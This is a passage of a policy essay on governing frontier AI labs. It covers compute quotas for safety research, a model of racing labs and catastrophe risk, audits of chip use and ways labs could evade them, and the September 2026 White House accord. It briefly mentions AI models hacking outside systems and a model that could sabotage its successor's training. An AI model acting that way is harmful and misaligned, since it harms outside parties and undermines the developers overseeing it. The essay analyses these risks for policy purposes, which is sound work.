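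Pay that works like a loan to the company looks more promising. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks had a lower risk of default in the financial crisis if their chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares. Executives may lose such pay if the bank fails, but it does not grow if a gamble succeeds. The researchers could not rule out that banks that were already cautious chose to pay their executives this way.

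A deferred bonus would matter little to a frontier lab founder with billions of dollars in shares, so a rule would have to restrict share sales as well. Even then, it would protect outsiders only if managers lost money when outsiders were harmed, and only if the harm appeared before the deferral ended. A four-year deferral might be long enough for an AI accident, but DuPont first paid its neighbours 21 years after its executives decided to keep polluting.

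### Setting the amount of safety research

A government could also dictate how a company divides its computing power, regardless of how the company weighs future harms. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that frontier labs use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

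Labs could cheat by calling capability research safety research, so the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A lab that used the share to improve its models would then pay for work that also benefited its competitors. But publication may make the research less useful, because labs won't want to test their newest secret methods in public. Under the proposal, the minimum share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked.

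Extra computing power for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan finds that taking it from customers loses less value in the baseline case, because slowing research delays the better service that finished models would bring. Taking it from research loses less value if a lab spends more than 64 percent of its computing power there, because each percentage point taken from a larger share causes less delay. Anthropic is above that level according to Gan's reading of its accounts, so it would lose less by taking the computing power from capability research.

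### Why a safety minimum is not enough

A safety minimum leaves labs free to race with the rest of their computing power. This is partly why raising the share used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent in Gan's model of three competing labs. The table compares this rule with a limit on capability research. Gan reports the risks in the first, third and fourth rows, and we calculated the others from the model's formulas.

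| Rule for all three labs | Share for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% for safety, if labs did not speed up | 50% | 18 months | 46% |
| 25% for safety, with labs free to speed up | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| 5% for safety, capability research limited to 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 25% for safety, capability research limited to 5% | 5% | 33 months | 12% |

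Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the higher safety share. The rest of the shortfall comes from diminishing returns, since five times as much computing power makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast. The model probably exaggerates how much the race speeds up, because its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. In the third row, they spend everything on research and safety and serve no customers, which no real lab could afford for long.

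The last row uses the AI Futures Project's percentages. Limiting capability research and raising the safety share reduce the risk much more together than either does alone, because the slower pace gives safety research more time to accumulate. The group expects some safety research to also make models more capable, by as much as putting another 5 percent of computing power into capability research would. With that effect included, the takeoff would last 28 months and the risk would be about 19 percent.

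### Checking how labs use their chips

A limit on research works only if someone can check it. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 plan builds on the job records described earlier. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, the lab would publish the totals and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the second group. An outside auditor would verify the report.

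Audited figures would also help enforce rules that don't mention computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a lab can evade nearly any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a lab determined to cheat. The lab could, for example, rent chips through another company or mislabel its research. With extra checks, they expect an error of 6 percent. If that is a share of total computing power, a lab limited to 15 percent for capability research might really use 21 percent. In Gan's model, its research would then run about 18 percent faster than it would at the limit. That error is tolerable, but the 6 percent is an estimate, and auditors have not yet tested it on an uncooperative lab.

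Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027, even if perfectly enforced, would delay the period of explosive AI progress by only a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Another option is to let labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This restricts labs most when progress is fastest, which is probably when the danger is greatest, whereas a limit on computing power causes most of its delay earlier. The age rule also delays when a model could sabotage the training of its successor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge the limit on computing power about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

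The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit the danger itself. Outside assessors with access to each lab would estimate its risk, and the government might allow, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Labs could then choose the cheapest way to stay under the limit, such as using a safer but less efficient design. But the estimates are matters of opinion, so companies would press the assessors for lower ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

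### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

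The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor how well aligned its models are and what they can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

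These controls could help when managers ignore bad news. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, directors would hear directly from the safety teams and auditors.

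But the accord sets no penalties and no minimum for safety spending, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The text says governments may later turn its steps into law.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from moving faster as it did before. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since they concern how labs control their models, not how fast they build new ones. A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail, because in Gan's model each lab would gain by breaking it. The accord could still lower the risk if the audits improved safety work, but the model does not cover how well auditors or directors do their jobs.

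### The case against strong measures

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, which the Washington think tank IFP says include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Among people alive today, the delay would reduce expected deaths only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. The estimates of danger cited earlier are high enough to make a reduction of that size plausible, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% should oppose the delay.

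Foreign rivals might also catch up. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. In Gan's model, the group's percentages would lengthen the takeoff by 15 months, or by 10 if safety research also improves capabilities. A rule that strict could therefore use up the whole lead. The group replies that China might adopt similar rules, and that the United States could speed up again if China did not. It adds that racing ahead helps little while Chinese spies can steal the models.

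Resuming research after a pause is also dangerous. If a lab stops research for a year while its computing power keeps doubling every six months, it restarts with four times the computing power and may advance faster than before. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He prefers rules that let the pace vary with how well society can cope.

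Strict rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. In Texas, the bond requirement drove out small operators, and a large lab can likewise afford auditors and insurance more easily than a start-up. Exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does, helps, but a small developer may still build a dangerous model. Some economists see an advantage in fewer competitors. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of firms in the race and support those that remain, so they can afford both safety and progress. Customers might then pay higher prices, and a few companies would hold more power. Labs that agree on a pace among themselves may also break antitrust law, and even the White House accord's plan for regular meetings has raised that concern.

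Governments may choose the wrong measure. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* warns that taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training all have significant downsides. A tax on output raises AI prices for customers but doesn't directly restrict the research that leads to more dangerous models. The essay instead recommends limiting the computing power companies use for internal research.

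IFP would impose limits only if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold set in advance. This avoids restricting companies over a danger that may never arise, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the threshold may be hard to recognize. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent of computing power now, so that auditors and records already exist if stricter rules become necessary. The lower end would require little change at Anthropic, where safety research already takes an estimated 4.4 percent of total computing power.
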